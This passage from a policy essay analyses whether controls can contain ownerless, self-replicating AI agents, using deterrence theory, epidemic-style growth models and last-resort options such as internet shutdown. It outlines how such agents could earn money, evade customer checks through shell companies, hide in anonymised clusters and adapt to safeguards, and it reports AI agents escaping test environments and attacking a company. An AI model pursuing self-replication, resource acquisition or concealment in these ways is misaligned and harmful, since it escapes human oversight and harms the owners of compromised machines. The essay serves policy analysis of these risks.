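Agents have other ways to earn. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, mentions freelance work and bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. One bounty can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million.

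The agents could turn money into computing power by setting up shell companies to get past basic customer checks. They could also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR's researchers estimated made up about 10% of the computing power available for running models. They could use this computing power to run more copies of themselves, which could then earn more money and rent or buy more chips.

To avoid shutdown, the agents would spread over many small, hidden clusters. After talking to specialists, the METR researchers concluded that agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they used known anonymity methods competently. That would be hard, because one copy that reuses a payment address could lead investigators to many others.

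The METR researchers found no decisive barrier at any stage, but disagreed about whether the agents would reach a dangerous scale. One reason to doubt that they would is competition from human criminals, who can run the same models and already want the same victims and stolen servers. Banks would also respond to a new wave of fraud worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What has changed since 2024

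Rohlf thought autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could find and exploit security flaws in real time. That reason no longer holds after the Palisade tests and the Hugging Face intrusion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that agents could not yet work alone long enough to escape human control. It also said that they could not reliably pass identity checks, and that AI systems had persisted despite attempts to shut them down only in laboratory experiments. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company for days. But the model never left OpenAI's computers, so the report's point about persistence still holds.

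A more direct test came in June with *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). Researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, from one machine into an isolated virtual network. On each target, the worm had to find a flaw, gain administrator access and start an independent copy of itself. A model small enough to run on a single graphics chip could keep the worm spreading. Individual attacks often failed, but running copies could keep trying a difficult target until one succeeded.

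In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Some experts thought people were misreading the summer's incidents. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents had done exactly what their training rewarded, inside very lax sandboxes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Both may be right about why the agents got out, but escaping through negligence doesn't make an agent easier to catch.

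By late 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a population of ownerless agents. In May, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had spread a locally run language model by self-replication in the wild (Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). In October, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

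Ownerless agents that hid well would leave little evidence, so the lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. It is stronger evidence against a large population, which would have to steal or rent so much computing power that some of its victims and suppliers would probably notice.

### Why having no owner might be decisive

Someone who thinks ownerless agents make controls pointless can argue from four premises:

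1. Nobody can punish an ownerless agent.
2. It needs no lawful seller, because it can steal computing power.
3. Capable models are already public, so nobody can withhold them.
4. Removing some copies leaves others to replace them.

If all four are true, controls burden lawful users and do nothing to the agent. In the formula, q is zero.

The first premise draws on a standard account of deterrence. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a would-be offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with its expected penalty, the chance of conviction times the punishment. A 10% chance of a $50,000 fine is an expected penalty of $5,000. That would deter someone indifferent to risk from stealing $3,000 but not $8,000.

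A court cannot convict an ownerless agent, and the agent has no liberty or lawful property to lose. As Rohlf puts it, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." The expected penalty, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the severity of the punishment, is therefore zero, and raising the maximum sentence does not change it.

The threat of deletion by defenders is a weak basis for policy. It might lead an agent that wants to keep running to avoid attacks that would provoke a search, but other agents may care only about finishing a task, or may not mind losing one copy out of a thousand.

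### Denial and the people around the agent

Denial works on an agent that fears nothing. A locked server keeps out a program whether or not the program expects punishment.

The law could not deter earlier computer worms either, but they still became less common. According to Rohlf, internet-wide worms were frequent until the 2010s, and early ones could infect more than a tenth of the machines on the internet within hours. Better-protected software, faster patching and organised efforts to neutralise outbreaks helped reduce them. Worms also declined because attackers came to prefer stealth and found more valuable uses for software flaws. Even so, WannaCry and NotPetya later spread through older versions of Windows.

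Punishment can still deter people who help the agent. Suppose an agent offers a man $5,000 to rent servers in his name. If he faces a 5% chance of conviction and would pay $200,000 to avoid the sentence, his expected penalty is $10,000 and he should refuse. The agent could offer $20,000 instead, but that would leave it less to spend on chips. The threat won't deter him if he doesn't know he is working for an AI agent.

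Most ownerless agents would once have had an owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that carry on as a "shadow population" after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Their actions are still attributable to that organisation. A law can punish a company for losing control of its agents, which gives the company a reason to limit how many copies they can make and how much they can spend.

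Investigators may not know at first whether an agent has an owner. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who was responsible. If the law excused people whose agents had escaped, criminals would falsely claim that theirs had escaped.

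The second premise overstates the agent's independence from lawful suppliers. Stolen computing power comes from lawful owners, who can take it back. An agent that pays instead needs someone to accept its money. It can hold cryptocurrency without a bank's approval, but it cannot openly hold an account in its own name. If police freeze an account, a human owner can go to court to recover the money. An agent would need a person or company to make the claim, and the claim could expose them, so the lack of an owner also helps the authorities.

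*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes AI systems that pay their own running costs and move between computers, so that no single actor can easily shut them down. Controls can still make such an agent unprofitable. At $2 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips costs $2,688 a week. An agent that earns $3,000 a week on it makes a profit of $312. If customer checks force the agent to use a reseller who charges 25% more, it loses $360 a week. It could then cut its costs by using a smaller model, which would probably earn less, or steal the server.

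The third premise is true of any model people have already downloaded. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous autonomous model as almost impossible to reverse. But the premise is no reason to oppose controls on unreleased models, which may be far more capable. Defenders may also have newer models than the agent does.

### When a leaky control is enough

The fourth premise is correct that defenders are unlikely to find every copy at once. But they may not need to if they remove copies faster than the agents replace them.

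In the simplest model, the number of copies N changes at the rate (r − d)N. Here r is the number of new footholds each copy gains per week, and d is the rate at which defenders remove copies. The population grows if r is larger than d and shrinks if r is smaller.

Researchers have used similar models for computer worms. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* applies the classical epidemic model to a worm that scans the internet for machines to infect. In this model, the number of infected machines grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as vulnerable machines run out.

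The rates below are invented, and each row starts with 1,000 copies. Without a new control, r is 0.30 and d is 0.20. The other rows show what happens if computer owners reduce r by improving their security.

| Effect of better security | r | d | Change in population | Copies after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | Doubles about every 7 weeks | About 181,000 |
| Prevents a quarter of new footholds | 0.225 | 0.20 | Doubles about every 28 weeks | About 3,700 |
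| Prevents 40% of new footholds | 0.18 | 0.20 | Halves about every 35 weeks | About 350 |

In the last row, agents get 60% of the footholds they would have had without the control, but the population still declines. A copy lasts five weeks on average, so it makes 1.5 successors without the control and 0.9 with it.

The share of attacks that a control stops can therefore be a poor guide to q. In this example, stopping 40% of new footholds prevents about 98% of the first year's harm if each copy does the same harm every week. The control would prevent a smaller share of the harm if a shortage of suitable machines slowed the agents even without it.

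### Where the model could fail

The real rates could be much worse. In the Palisade tests, each copy took an hour or less to set up, so a copy that could find new targets easily might gain 100 footholds a week. If owners took an average of ten days to find and remove a copy, the removal rate d would be about 0.7 per week, and a control would have to prevent more than 99% of new footholds to reverse the growth.

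Such a population would soon fill nearly every machine it could use, so better security would limit its size. In the earlier example of exposed AI servers, the population would fill about 700 machines instead of 3,500, but the agents would survive.

*AgentWorm* (2026) models a case in which removal alone cannot stop the spread of a malicious instruction, which passes between AI agents without copying their parameters. Each infected agent infects 4.2 others per cycle if all the agents use the most compliant model tested, and 2.0 if they use the most resistant. Operators clean up 5% of infections per cycle. Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of the agents end up infected. If operators cleaned up every infected agent once per cycle, each agent would already have infected two others, so operators would also have to prevent most new infections.

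Agents could also adapt. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, compares safeguards with antibiotics, which can kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to spread. If the surviving copies in the last row of the table hide better and d falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the population doubles about every 23 weeks.

New escapes can sustain a population of agents that would otherwise die out. If r is 0.18, d is 0.20 and ten more agents escape each week, the population settles at 500 copies. Cadotte shows that if a growing population of authorised agents keeps producing unauthorised copies, the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit, even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Developers' containment duties therefore matter even when defenders are good at removing escaped agents.

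Uncoordinated controls are another danger. Cadotte proves that two rules can each wipe out a population when used alone but let it grow when defenders alternate them. Suppose that under the first rule, each copy on a cloud server can place two copies on home computers, where they cannot reproduce. Under the second rule, each copy on a home computer can place two copies on cloud servers, where they cannot reproduce. Either rule alone ends the population within two generations. But if defenders switch rules every generation, a population that starts on cloud servers under the first rule doubles every generation.

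Agents can also move to places with weaker protection. Suppose a country with a fifth of the world's suitable machines prevents 40% of new footholds on its own territory. Worldwide, r falls only from 0.30 to 0.276, and the population doubles about every nine weeks instead of every seven.

A control could also come too late. A population of 100,000 agents that halves every 35 weeks takes more than six years to fall below 100. Small populations may also be easier to eliminate. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a population of collaborating agents must pass a threshold size before it takes off. If agents depend on one another to succeed, a group below the threshold could die out under little pressure. But nobody has measured such a threshold in the wild.

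These objections weaken the case for relying on any single control, but they do not show that q must be zero. That would be true only if controls had no useful effect on how fast agents spread, how quickly owners remove them or how many machines they can use. The evidence for this is poor. The evidence that realistic controls would push r below d is also poor, because nobody has observed an ownerless population and measured either rate.

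### Measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if earlier measures had failed. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks only at technical measures that could have global reach and that one country might take at short notice, so he leaves out local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre.

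Many ownerless agents would not justify anything so drastic. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research divide loss of control into three degrees: minor deviations that are fairly easy to contain, events that cause great damage but can be contained at a high cost, and permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. A few hundred agents running scams are far less serious than the third degree.

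A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion produces a field strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside. Metal siding without windows, for example, reduces the field tenfold. The attack could wreck the electricity grid that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

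*Internet shutdown.* Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- *Withdrawing routes.* The largest networks could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between them. The American government would need simultaneous control of nearly all of these networks, and many are based abroad.
- *Disabling the address book.* The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI agent could use numerical addresses directly.
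- *Cutting physical connections.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

An internet shutdown would slow the AI's spread but would not delete any copies. People would then have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

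One type of specialised AI, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needs. Another type would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might have a decisive advantage, because it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find. But it might be too slow to win if humans controlled it tightly, and giving it more freedom might turn it into a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

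He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention especially important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Barnett also doubts that pulses or shutdowns would be enough, since some data centres are shielded.

These measures would burden innocent people much more than the controls that critics now oppose. An internet shutdown would affect hospitals, banks and people who had never used an AI model. If going without earlier controls makes a government more likely to resort to such a measure, that added risk is a reason to have the controls.

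The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed identity checks on cloud customers would cost at most $172 million a year. If a shutdown would cost $1 trillion, the checks would pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of one by about one in 5,800, even with no other benefit.

A critic can fairly object that nobody can measure a change that small, and that the same reasoning could justify almost any control if the imagined disaster is large enough. The calculation is a reason to take cheap precautions that also have ordinary benefits, such as securing servers, but a poor reason to accept an expensive or intrusive rule without evidence that it would slow agents down.

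### The four questions for ownerless agents

An ownerless agent loses time, money and copies when it evades controls, but it feels no fear. A single copy may evade them with little loss, but controls are more likely to make a difference against a growing population, which has to evade them repeatedly.

These agents get both their models and their machines through *leakage*. One leaked model can be copied to run any number of agents, but every copy needs hardware whose owner can take it back.

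The first ownerless agents might well come from actors who obey the rules, through a failed test, a stolen model or a forgotten deployment. Duties to contain agents and to report escapes quickly would work while an agent still had an owner to obey them. They would affect a person who deliberately set an agent loose only through the threat of punishment.

The effect on defenders depends on how early they act. Securing servers protects defenders, and identity checks slightly reduce their privacy and take some of their time. An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown could disable the computers and networks they would need to find the remaining copies.
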